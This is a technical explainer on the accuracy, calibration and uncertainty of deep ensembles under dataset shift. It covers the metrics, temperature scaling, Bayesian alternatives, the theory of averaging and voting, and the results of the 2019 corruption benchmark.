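# Deep ensembles under dataset shift: accuracy, calibration and uncertainty

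## What a deep ensemble is and how its uncertainty is measured

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained on the same task and data from different random seeds. Its prediction is the average of the probabilities given by these networks, which are called its members. The case for deep ensembles rests largely on how they behave when the data change. For example, a classifier for chest X-rays gives each image a probability for every diagnosis in its training data, and the largest of these is its confidence. If confidence tracks accuracy, a hospital can use it to decide which scans to send to a radiologist, such as all those below 0.9. But when the images come from another hospital's scanner or a later year, or are slightly blurred, accuracy often drops more than confidence, so predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 are correct less often than before.

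Dataset shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a model receives in use. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, the first large benchmark of uncertainty methods under shift, distinguish two cases. In the milder case, the inputs look different but still belong to the known classes, such as a blurred photograph of a dog. "Shifted data" here means data of this kind. In the other case, the inputs belong to none of the known classes, such as a letter of the alphabet given to a digit classifier. These inputs are often called out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Every class the model can predict for them is wrong, so accuracy and calibration have no meaning, and one can only check whether the model spreads its probability across the classes as it should. A method that is good at flagging letters may still be overconfident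 about blurred digits.

### The recipe

The standard recipe for deep ensembles comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). Contest teams had already averaged networks to raise accuracy. Lakshminarayanan et al. asked whether averaging would also improve the predicted probabilities, and whether it could compete with Bayesian neural networks, which were harder to implement and slower to train.

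The method requires a loss function that is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best only when the forecast equals the true probability. Suppose that 70% of a certain kind of ambiguous image belong to class A and the rest to class B. Under squared error, summed over the two classes, the average loss is 0.42 for a forecast of 0.7 for class A, 0.50 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.60 for a forecast of 1.0, so both overconfidence and excessive caution raise the loss. Cross-entropy, which most people already use to train classifiers, is also a proper scoring rule, so they can adopt the method without changing how a single network is trained.

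Each of the $M$ members then trains on the whole dataset, from its own random initial weights and with the examples in its own random order. The members do not interact, so they can train in parallel. For a new input $x$ the ensemble returns the equally weighted average

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{\theta_m}(y \mid x),$$

where $\theta_m$ stands for the weights of member $m$. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended five members. The average runs over probabilities and not over logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities in its last step. Averaging logits gives a different confidence.

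Random seeds are enough to make the members differ, because neural networks have many local optima and a new initialization and data order lead to a different solution. The older method is bagging, in which each member trains on a bootstrap sample, that is, $N$ draws with replacement from a dataset of $N$ examples. A given example appears at least once with probability $1-(1-1/N)^N$, which approaches $1-1/e \approx 0.632$ for large $N$, so each member trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Losing that data is worthwhile for a learner that would otherwise produce the same model every time, but when Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried bagging with neural networks, their results got worse.

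The original recipe also included adversarial training as an optional step. This adds copies of the training inputs in which every value moves by 1% of its range in whichever direction raises the loss. It helped at every ensemble size on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, it helped slightly with a single network and less and less as the ensemble grew. Later work largely left it out, and "deep ensemble" now usually means networks trained independently on the full dataset from random initialisations, which is how Ovadia and colleagues describe theirs.

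For regression, where the target is a number, each member outputs a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$ and trains on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. The ensemble is then a mixture of Gaussians with

$$\mu_*(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m(x), \qquad \sigma_*^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(\sigma_m^2(x) + \mu_m^2(x)\right) - \mu_*^2(x).$$

The variance formula can be rewritten as the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. If two members predict 10 and 14, each with variance 1, the ensemble predicts 12 with variance $1 + 4 = 5$, where the 4 comes from the difference between their predictions. A common shortcut is to train ordinary networks on squared error and use only the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. This did worse than learned variances in a toy problem of 20 noisy points on a cubic curve.

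### Scoring the probabilities

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the frequency with which it is right. Out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it, the probability of a correct prediction given confidence $p$ should equal $p$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1. No finite test set can check this exactly, so the usual summary groups predictions of similar confidence into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

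$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_s) - \mathrm{conf}(B_s)\bigr|,$$

where $B_s$ is the set of predictions in bin $s$, $n$ is the number of predictions in all, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence within the bin. Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions fall in a bin with mean confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and the other 400 in a bin with mean confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.60. The ECE is then $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.07$, or 7%.

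ECE is popular because it is easy to read, but it is the weakest of the common metrics. It changes with the number and placement of the bins. It is also not a proper scoring rule, so a useless model can get a perfect score. For example, if ten classes are equally common, a model that gives each class a probability of 0.1 on every input has confidence 0.1, accuracy 10% and an ECE of zero. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) adds that ECE depends only on the top class and that its estimate is biased by an amount that can differ between models. Small differences in ECE between two methods therefore deserve little weight.

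The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label, averaged over the test set. It is a proper scoring rule, but it is very sensitive to small probabilities. A probability of 0.001 for the true label gives a loss of 6.9 and a probability of 0.000001 gives 13.8, although both forecasts are, for most purposes, equally wrong. A few such cases can change the average for a whole test set. NLL also depends heavily on accuracy. Ashukha and colleagues found a correlation above 0.86 between accuracy and log-likelihood across the image models they compared, so a better NLL does not necessarily mean better confidence estimates.

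The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(p(k \mid x) - \mathbf{1}[k = y]\bigr)^2 .$$

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule. Because it runs only from 0 to 2, no single prediction can dominate the average. But it hardly registers differences among small probabilities, which makes it poorly suited to rare events. In a two-class problem, the two bad forecasts above would score 1.996 and 2.000. The score can be split into one part that measures calibration and another that measures how far the predictions depart, informatively, from the base rates of the classes. An improvement may come from either part. Published scores may not be directly comparable, because several papers, including Lakshminarayanan et al. and Ovadia et al., divide the sum by the number of classes.

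On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, that division makes the score 1,000 times smaller. The results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues for their Inception network are below, with the sum restored.

| Members | Top-1 error | NLL | Brier score (summed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.275 |

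On every measure, adding a second member helps more than adding the next three combined, and going from five members to ten adds little. These figures are in-distribution, meaning that the test images are of the same kind as the training images. Accuracy improved along with the other two scores, so the figures do not show how much of the gain came from better calibration.

### The rivals

Temperature scaling needs the least computation of the competing methods and corrects the network's output without changing the network. It divides the logits by a single number $T$ before the network converts them into probabilities. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.88 at $T = 1$ and 0.73 at $T = 2$. One fits $T$ by minimising NLL on held-out data, which takes a fraction of a second. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues used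 temperature scaling to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, from 16.5% to 1.3%. Newer architectures often need less correction, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) observe in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, citing *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021).

Temperature scaling assumes that the held-out data and the data in use come from the same distribution, which is not true under dataset shift. A value of $T$ fitted on sharp images is applied unchanged to blurred ones. Ashukha and colleagues showed that the ranking of ensembling methods by log-likelihood can change with $T$, and argued for comparing methods only with each at its own best temperature. Ensembles tend to start with a better temperature than single networks, so a comparison without this step can credit the ensemble with an advantage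 that the single network would also have had after fitting $T$. Fitting $T$ is harder under shift, because it requires labelled examples of the shifted data.

The remaining rivals are Bayesian. A Bayesian neural network does not settle on one set of weights $\theta$. It starts from a prior distribution over weights, updates it on the training data $\mathcal{D}$ to a posterior $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$, and averages the predictions of all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability:

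$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta .$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of practical size. Approximate methods replace the posterior with a distribution that is easier to handle, and most average the predictions over a few samples from it. A deep ensemble also averages predictions, with its $M$ trained networks as the samples, so the methods differ mainly in where their samples come from.

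Monte Carlo dropout takes multiple predictions from a single trained network. Dropout switches off random units at each training step to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on at prediction time, running the same input through the network many times and averaging the results. They proved that training with dropout amounts to approximate inference in a particular Bayesian model, a deep Gaussian process. The method works on a network already trained with dropout, without retraining. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted the Bayesian interpretation, arguing that a sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the data, while users often fix the dropout rate without reference to it. They thought it more natural to regard dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights.

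Variational inference learns the distribution over weights during training. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) replaces each weight's single value with the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, which doubles the number of parameters. Each training step draws random weights from these Gaussians and adjusts the means and standard deviations. The objective has one term for how well the sampled weights explain the data and another for how much the learned distribution differs from the prior.

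The Laplace approximation is applied after ordinary training. It places a Gaussian over the weights, centred on the trained values, and takes the covariance from the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss curves sharply and wide where it is flat. The number of entries in the full Hessian is the square of the number of weights, so in practice people simplify it or apply the method only to the last layer. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) stress in *Laplace Redux* that the method works on any trained network, even one downloaded from the internet. However, the last-layer version treats everything below that layer as certain, including the features that a new scanner might disrupt.

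Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their tests against Monte Carlo dropout as evidence about dataset shift, but the main tests used inputs from classes the networks had not been trained on. They trained networks on MNIST digits and tested them on NotMNIST, a set of letter images. As the number of members grew, the ensemble's probabilities spread out over the classes much faster than those of dropout with the same number of samples, and dropout remained highly confident about some of the letters. This is a real advantage, but it left open how well an ensemble's confidence matches its accuracy on inputs that belong to one of the training classes.

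### Disagreement and the two kinds of uncertainty

The spread of the probabilities in that experiment is measured by their entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. High entropy can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty is ambiguity in the data, such as a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the distinction. A single network's entropy mixes the two, but the differences between an ensemble's members can help separate them.

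The usual way to use those differences, set out for Bayesian networks in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), splits the entropy of the averaged prediction $\bar p$ into two terms:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{mean member entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

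The mean member entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting it from the total entropy leaves the mutual information, which represents epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information measures how much one would learn about the label, on average, by finding out which member to believe. Three two-member ensembles on a two-class problem illustrate this split, with entropies in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

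| Member predictions | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information | Variance of the first probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.16 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.01 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

All three return the same averaged prediction, (0.5, 0.5), so a user can't distinguish them from the average alone. In the top row, each member is fairly confident but they disagree, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. In the bottom row, both members give the classes similar probabilities, so choosing one member over the other would not reduce the uncertainty.

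The middle row shows that results about disagreement can depend on which measure the researchers chose. Its members predict different labels, as those in the top row do, so the two ensembles have the same rate of differing labels. But the top row's mutual information is about eighteen times as large, and the variance of its probabilities is sixteen times as large. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences (a measure of how far one distribution lies from another) from each member to the average, which equals $M$ times the mutual information.

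It is unclear how far mutual information can be interpreted as epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the quantity is Bayesian, because it treats the weights as random draws from a posterior. The members of a deep ensemble come from a few training runs, and the training procedure does not ensure that they are posterior samples. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either, depending on the model class and the input features. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) lists several recent studies that question whether the decomposition's two terms isolate these two kinds of uncertainty.

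Dataset shift complicates the common textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that more data of the same kind can remove from uncertainty that only a richer source of data can remove. The X-ray classifier may well have the second kind, since its members might still disagree as much about images from the new scanner after training on a million more from the old one.

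## What the mathematics of averaging guarantees on shifted data

On shifted data every member of an ensemble may get worse. By some measures, though, the averaged prediction can never be worse than the members are on average. This follows from Jensen's inequality: for a convex function, the value at an average is at most the average of the values. The negative log-likelihood and the Brier score are both convex in the predicted probabilities. Write $p_m$ for the probabilities of member $m$ and $\bar p$ for their average. Then for an input with true label $y$,

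$$-\log \bar p(y) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_m -\log p_m(y), \qquad \mathrm{BS}(\bar p, y) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{BS}(p_m, y).$$

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument to explain why ensembles outperform their members. Both inequalities hold for each input, whatever its true label, so they also hold on average over any test set, including one of blurred photographs or X-rays from a new scanner. The proof does not depend on how the members were trained, so it also applies to members with different architectures and to Monte Carlo dropout samples.

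For the Brier score there is an exact formula for the gain. A member's error on class $k$ is its distance from the ensemble plus the ensemble's own error, $(p_m(k) - \bar p(k)) + (\bar p(k) - \mathbf{1}[k=y])$. After squaring and averaging over the members, the cross term disappears, because the members' deviations from their own mean add up to zero. Summing over the classes leaves

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{BS}(p_m, y) - \mathrm{BS}(\bar p, y) = \sum_{k}\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \bigl(p_m(k) - \bar p(k)\bigr)^2 .$$

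The right-hand side is the variance of the members' predictions, summed over classes. Abe and colleagues reverse the identity's sign in their main text, which would imply that the ensemble is worse than its members. The derivation in their appendix has the correct sign.

Suppose that three members give the true class of a two-class problem probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

| | Probability of the true class | NLL | Brier score |
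|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.02 |
| Member B | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.32 |
| Member C | 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.98 |
| Mean of the three scores | | 0.607 | 0.44 |
| Ensemble | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.32 |

The variance for the true class is $(0.3^2 + 0^2 + 0.3^2)/3 = 0.06$. The other class has the same variance, so the total is 0.12, which is the difference between 0.44 and 0.32.

The variance does not depend on the true label. If the other class were the true one, the mean Brier score would be 0.84 and the ensemble's 0.72, which is still a difference of 0.12. A hospital could therefore use unlabelled scans to calculate how much averaging improves on the members' mean Brier score, even though it could calculate neither score. It could not do this for the NLL, because that gain depends on the label and is 0.096 if the first class is true and 0.276 if the other is.

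Now suppose that a shift leads all three members to give the true class a probability of 0.1. The ensemble also gives 0.1, so its NLL of 2.303 and Brier score of 1.62 are the same as each member's. The inequalities still hold, but averaging improves neither score. This could happen if every member had learned to rely on the same feature, such as a marking that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, and images from a new scanner lacked it.

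The ensemble can also do worse than its best member, as in the table, where member A does far better on both scores. Over a whole test set, the ensemble can beat all of its members, because different members may do best on different inputs. If one member gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on one input and 0.3 on another, and a second member does the reverse, each has a mean NLL of 0.655 and the ensemble has 0.511. But when one member predicts much better than the rest under a shift, averaging it with the others can make the predictions worse. Finding that member would normally require labelled examples of the shifted data.

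### Accuracy

Jensen's inequality does not apply to accuracy, because the error rate is not a convex function of the probabilities. If three members assign the true class probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 in a two-class problem, two of them are right, but the average is 0.43 and the ensemble is wrong. The ensemble's NLL is still lower than the members' mean, at 0.836 compared with 1.108.

A majority vote would have given the right answer here, and most of the theory on accuracy concerns votes. Its oldest result is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If jurors decide independently, and each is right with the same probability above one half, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict. Networks trained on the same data are not independent, since they tend to make many of the same mistakes. Without independence, the only general guarantee is that the vote's error rate is at most twice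 the members' average error rate, because at least half of the members must be wrong wherever the vote is wrong. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) traces this bound to work from 1998.

*When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) shows that the vote's error rate can come arbitrarily close to this limit. Suppose 49 of 100 networks are always right and the other 51 are wrong on the same 10% of inputs. The networks' average error rate is 5.1%, and the vote's is 10%. Shift could produce this pattern if slightly more than half of the networks relied on a feature that the shift destroys.

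To rule out such cases, Theisen and colleagues introduce a condition that they call competence. Let $W$ be the share of members that are wrong on a randomly chosen input. The ensemble is competent if, for every $t$ between 0 and 1/2,

$$P\bigl(t \le W < \tfrac12\bigr) \;\ge\; P\bigl(\tfrac12 \le W \le 1-t\bigr).$$

An ensemble is competent, roughly, if its close votes are right at least as often as they are wrong. The 100 networks fail this test because all their close votes are wrong. Theisen and colleagues prove that when an ensemble is competent, the vote's error rate is no higher than the members' average.

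How much lower it is depends on how often the members disagree compared with how often they are wrong. Let $e$ be the members' average error rate, $d$ the rate at which two randomly drawn members predict different labels, and $r$ the fraction of $e$ that voting removes. For a competent ensemble and $K$ classes,

$$\frac{d}{e} \;\ge\; r \;\ge\; \frac{2(K-1)}{K}\cdot\frac{d}{e} - \frac{3K-4}{K}.$$

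The upper limit holds even without competence. Suppose the members of a ten-class ensemble have an average error rate of 20% on shifted data. If two members disagree on 10% of the inputs, voting can remove at most half of the errors, so the vote's error rate is at least 10%. If they disagree on 32% of the inputs, voting removes at least 28% of the errors, so the vote's error rate is at most 14.4%. More disagreement under shift does not by itself mean a larger relative gain, because the error rate can rise faster than disagreement. If the error rate doubles while disagreement rises by half, the upper limit on $r$ falls by a quarter.

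Checking competence requires labels. Theisen and colleagues checked it for ensembles of five image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. Competence held on the original test images, a newly collected test set and several sets of artificially corrupted images. In ensembles of language models, it failed slightly on two of seven tasks, possibly because the test sets were small. They also found that voting helped much less when the members had fitted their training data perfectly, as large networks often do. Many such ensembles had a ratio $d/e$ below 1, and every CIFAR-10 ensemble with a ratio below 1 had members that fitted their training data perfectly.

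These theorems concern voting, while a deep ensemble averages probabilities, and the example of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 shows that the two methods can give different labels. The theorems give reason to expect that averaging raises accuracy on moderately shifted images, but they do not prove it.

### Confidence and calibration

An ensemble's confidence on any input is at most the mean confidence of its members:

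$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(k) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_k p_m(k).$$

The ensemble's confidence can't exceed its members' mean confidence, because no member gives the ensemble's chosen class more probability than it gives its own top class. Averaging reduces confidence below that mean only where members predict different labels. In the table above, the members' confidences are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 (the last in the wrong class). Their mean is 0.73, and the ensemble's confidence is 0.6.

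Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, use this inequality to show that if the ensemble and each of its members have mean confidence equal to accuracy over the test set, the ensemble is no more accurate than its average member. The ensemble's accuracy then equals its mean confidence, which is at most the members' mean confidence, and that equals their mean accuracy. If averaging members whose mean confidence equals their accuracy does raise accuracy, the ensemble must therefore be underconfident. For example, if the members have a mean confidence and accuracy of 80%, and the ensemble has a mean confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 84%, the ensemble's confidence is 8 points too low.

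Rahaman and Thiery (2020) prove in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* that, with two classes, underconfidence appears even if accuracy stays the same. If a model's probabilities were exactly right, its expected Brier score would be $1 - \sum_k p(k)^2$. The actual score minus the expected score averages zero for a calibrated model, and tends to be positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. Averaging lowers the actual score by the variance of the predictions and raises the expected score by the same amount, so the difference falls by twice the variance. In the table, the members' mean difference is $0.44 - 0.36 = 0.08$ and the ensemble's is $0.32 - 0.48 = -0.16$. One input is not enough to judge calibration, but the same arithmetic applies to averages over a test set. The ensemble is therefore underconfident if its members are calibrated and any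 two of them give different predictions.

Members are usually overconfident under shift, so when averaging lowers confidence, it corrects in the right direction. The size of the correction depends on how much the members differ, which need not match how overconfident they are. If all three members give the true class a probability of 0.1 and the wrong class 0.9, so does the ensemble. Rahaman and Thiery trained ensembles on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that accuracy fell relative to confidence as test images became less similar to the training images. The ensembles spread their probabilities more widely on unfamiliar images, but not enough to offset the loss of accuracy.

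Averaging can also make calibration worse on shifted data. In another experiment, Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on the same small amount of data with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to leave networks underconfident. They tested the networks on images with added noise.

| | Accuracy | NLL | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual networks, mean | 59.4% | 1.237 | 0.549 | 6.6% |
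| Ensemble | 64.6% | 1.145 | 0.511 | 15.1% |

The NLL and Brier score improved, as averaging guarantees, and the variance identity puts the average variance of the members' predictions at about 0.038. Accuracy also rose, but the ECE more than doubled because the networks were already underconfident and averaging lowered confidence further. Whether ensembles are "better under shift" therefore depends on the metric.

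### Ensembles of overparameterised models

Jensen's inequality compares an ensemble with its own members. Someone who can afford to train five networks could train one larger network instead, and for one simplified kind of model there is theory about how the two compare. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study random-feature regression. This resembles a neural network whose hidden layer keeps its random initial weights, so that training adjusts only the output weights $\theta_i$:

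$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \phi(\omega_i, x)\,\theta_i .$$

Each $\omega_i$ is a random draw that defines one feature. The model is overparameterised when it has more features than training examples, $D > N$. Many choices of $\theta$ then fit the training data exactly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. The members share their training data and differ only in their random features, much as deep ensemble members differ only in their seeds. Dern and colleagues also assume that the features do not have very heavy tails, that the feature matrix on the training data has full rank, and, for the main theorem, that training uses no regularisation. ReLU features, the most common kind, can violate the rank condition, but close approximations to them satisfy it.

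Under these assumptions, their theorem states that an infinite ensemble makes the same prediction, at every input, as a single model with infinitely many features. That prediction is

$$h_\infty(x) = k_N(x)^\top K^{-1} y,$$

where $y$ is the vector of training targets, $k(x,x')$ is the expected product of a random feature's values at $x$ and $x'$, $k_N(x)$ lists this quantity between $x$ and each training input, and $K$ contains it for all pairs of training inputs. Because the equality applies to each input separately, it leaves no room for a shift on which the infinite ensemble does better than the infinitely wide model. Models with fewer features than training examples behave differently. Averaging them acts as a form of regularisation, which is one reason why intuitions from older ensembles do not carry over.

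The theorem is slightly too strong as stated. Its proof splits the features of a new input into a part that the training features account for and a remainder that is uncorrelated with them. The proof works only if the remainder's contribution averages to zero. This holds for Gaussian features, where a lack of correlation implies independence, but not for all features that meet the theorem's assumptions. For example, suppose there is one training example, with target 1, and each random feature equals 1 or 2 with equal probability on that example and always equals 1 on the new input. The infinitely wide model predicts $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$. A member with two features predicts 1, 0.6 or 0.5, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the infinite ensemble predicts 0.675. The gap shrinks as the members get wider, so the theorem is a good approximation for wide members. With 200 features the gap is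 only about 0.0005, which fits the simulations of Dern and colleagues, who averaged 10,000 models of that width and saw no difference from the infinitely wide model.

It changes how one should interpret the variance among members. If their average equals the infinitely wide model, the variance at an input is the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and that model's. It measures how much the prediction would change with more features, while people usually take it as a sign of too little data. With Gaussian features the two interpretations partly agree, because the variance is

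$$\mathrm{Var}\,[h(x)] = \frac{r^2(x)\,\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2}{D - N - 1},$$

where $\lVert h_\infty\rVert$ is a norm that does not depend on $x$, and $r^2(x)$ is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian regression model. This posterior variance is typically small near the training data and larger far from it, so here disagreement does pick out unfamiliar inputs. The size of the disagreement still depends on the width of the members. With 100 training examples, going from 201 features to 1,101 cuts the variance to a tenth, although nobody has collected any more data. For ReLU features, Dern and colleagues found that even the pattern across inputs can differ substantially from $r^2(x)$.

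The same formula can compare an ensemble with a single model that has the same total number of features. Averaging five members with 1,101 features each divides the variance by five, which makes the denominator 5,000. A single model with all 5,505 features has a denominator of 5,404, so its variance is slightly lower. Dern and colleagues also give a general bound on the difference between a finite ensemble and a single model of the same total size, but it contains a term that does not shrink as the models grow, so the variance comparison is the better reason to expect similar errors from the two.

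It is less clear how much of this applies to deep ensembles, whose hidden layers learn their features during training. Dern and colleagues trained small networks to predict California house prices and found a similar but weaker match between ensembles and large single networks. Contrary to the theory, the ensembles' predictions varied less between training runs than the large networks' did. The theory also concerns regression with squared error, so it does not directly apply to classifier calibration.

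These proofs do not determine how large the effects are on a particular shift. Jensen's inequality assumes nothing about the data, so it holds on every shift, but it cannot be used to tell a new scanner on which the members give 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 from one on which they all give 0.1. It takes labelled examples of shifted data to measure the average member's loss on the new scans, the competence of the ensemble, and how well the members' disagreement matches their overconfidence.

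## Benchmarks with graded, artificial shift

Labelled examples of artificially shifted data are easy to get, because one can damage the images of an ordinary test set by a known amount and keep their labels. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published the standard collections of this kind, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, in 2019. These datasets contain the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur, simulated weather and digital faults such as JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity.

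Because the photographs and labels stay the same, any fall in accuracy must come from the corruption, and the five severity levels show how accuracy and confidence change as the corruption worsens. Data from a new hospital rarely allow such a clean comparison, since the scanner, patients and disease rates may all differ at once. However, the results depend on which corruptions the benchmark includes. Averaging over them does not weight fog or blur by how often they occur in use, and severity 3 of one corruption may do far more damage than severity 3 of another. These benchmarks also leave the frequency of each class unchanged. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that findings on synthetic corruptions may not hold on more realistic shifts.

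### The 2019 benchmark

The common view that deep ensembles are the most reliable choice under shift comes largely from Ovadia and colleagues. They compared ensembles of ten networks with a single network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, and versions of the last two that need less computation because they treat only the final layer as random. They tuned the methods on held-out in-distribution data, except on ImageNet, and used no shifted data for training or tuning.

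The main image tests used residual networks, a standard type of convolutional network, with 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. Applying 16 types of corruption at five intensities gave 80 shifted versions of each test set. The paper's appendix lists the quartiles of each metric over these versions. The 75th-percentile column for ECE describes fairly severe shift, since only a quarter of the versions have a higher ECE.

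| ECE | CIFAR-10, 25th | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th | ImageNet, 25th | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Last-layer dropout | 6.9% | 13.6% | 29.2% | 3.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
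| Variational inference | 2.9% | 6.4% | 18.7% | – | – | – |
| Last-layer variational inference | 5.8% | 13.5% | 27.5% | 6.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

The ensemble's advantage is largest under heavy shift. At the 75th percentile, its ECE is well under half the single network's on CIFAR-10 and about a third of it on ImageNet. It has no clear lead under mild shift, since at the 25th percentile dropout has a lower ECE on both datasets and temperature scaling has a lower one on CIFAR-10. The quartiles are computed separately for each method, so the same percentile may reflect different corruptions for different methods.

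The ensemble does better more consistently on the proper scoring rules, with the best Brier score and NLL at all three quartiles on both datasets. The medians are below.

| | CIFAR-10 Brier | CIFAR-10 NLL | ImageNet Brier | ImageNet NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 1.120 | 0.733 | 2.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.871 | 0.726 | 2.837 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.771 | 0.754 | 3.046 |
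| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.823 | – | – |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.653 | 0.667 | 2.446 |

On ImageNet, dropout was better calibrated than the single network, with less than half the median ECE, but its predictions were less informative, so its Brier score and NLL were worse.

In the appendix, the CIFAR-10 rows for NLL are in reverse order, with the largest values labelled as the 25th percentile, though this does not affect the medians. The paper's formula divides the Brier score by the number of classes, but the scores in its tables must be undivided sums, since with 1,000 classes a divided score could not exceed 0.002.

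### Why a temperature fitted on clean images fails

Temperature scaling reduced the single network's ECE on CIFAR-10 by 61% at the 25th percentile but by only 38% at the 75th. On ImageNet, the reductions were 46% and 21%. Most of the error remained under heavy shift on both datasets.

A simplified two-class network shows how this can happen. Suppose that on clean images its two logits always differ by 4, which gives a confidence of 0.98, and that its accuracy is 0.90. Dividing the logits by 1.82 lowers the confidence to 0.90. Now suppose that blur reduces the original difference to 3 and the accuracy to 0.70.

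| | Accuracy | Confidence, unscaled | Confidence at $T = 1.82$ | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.82 |
| Blurred images | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 3.54 |

The scaled network is better calibrated than the unscaled one on blurred images, but its confidence is still 14 points too high. The fitted temperature reflects how overconfident the network was on clean images. It would stay correct under shift only if the logits shrank enough to match the fall in accuracy, which ordinary training does not ensure.

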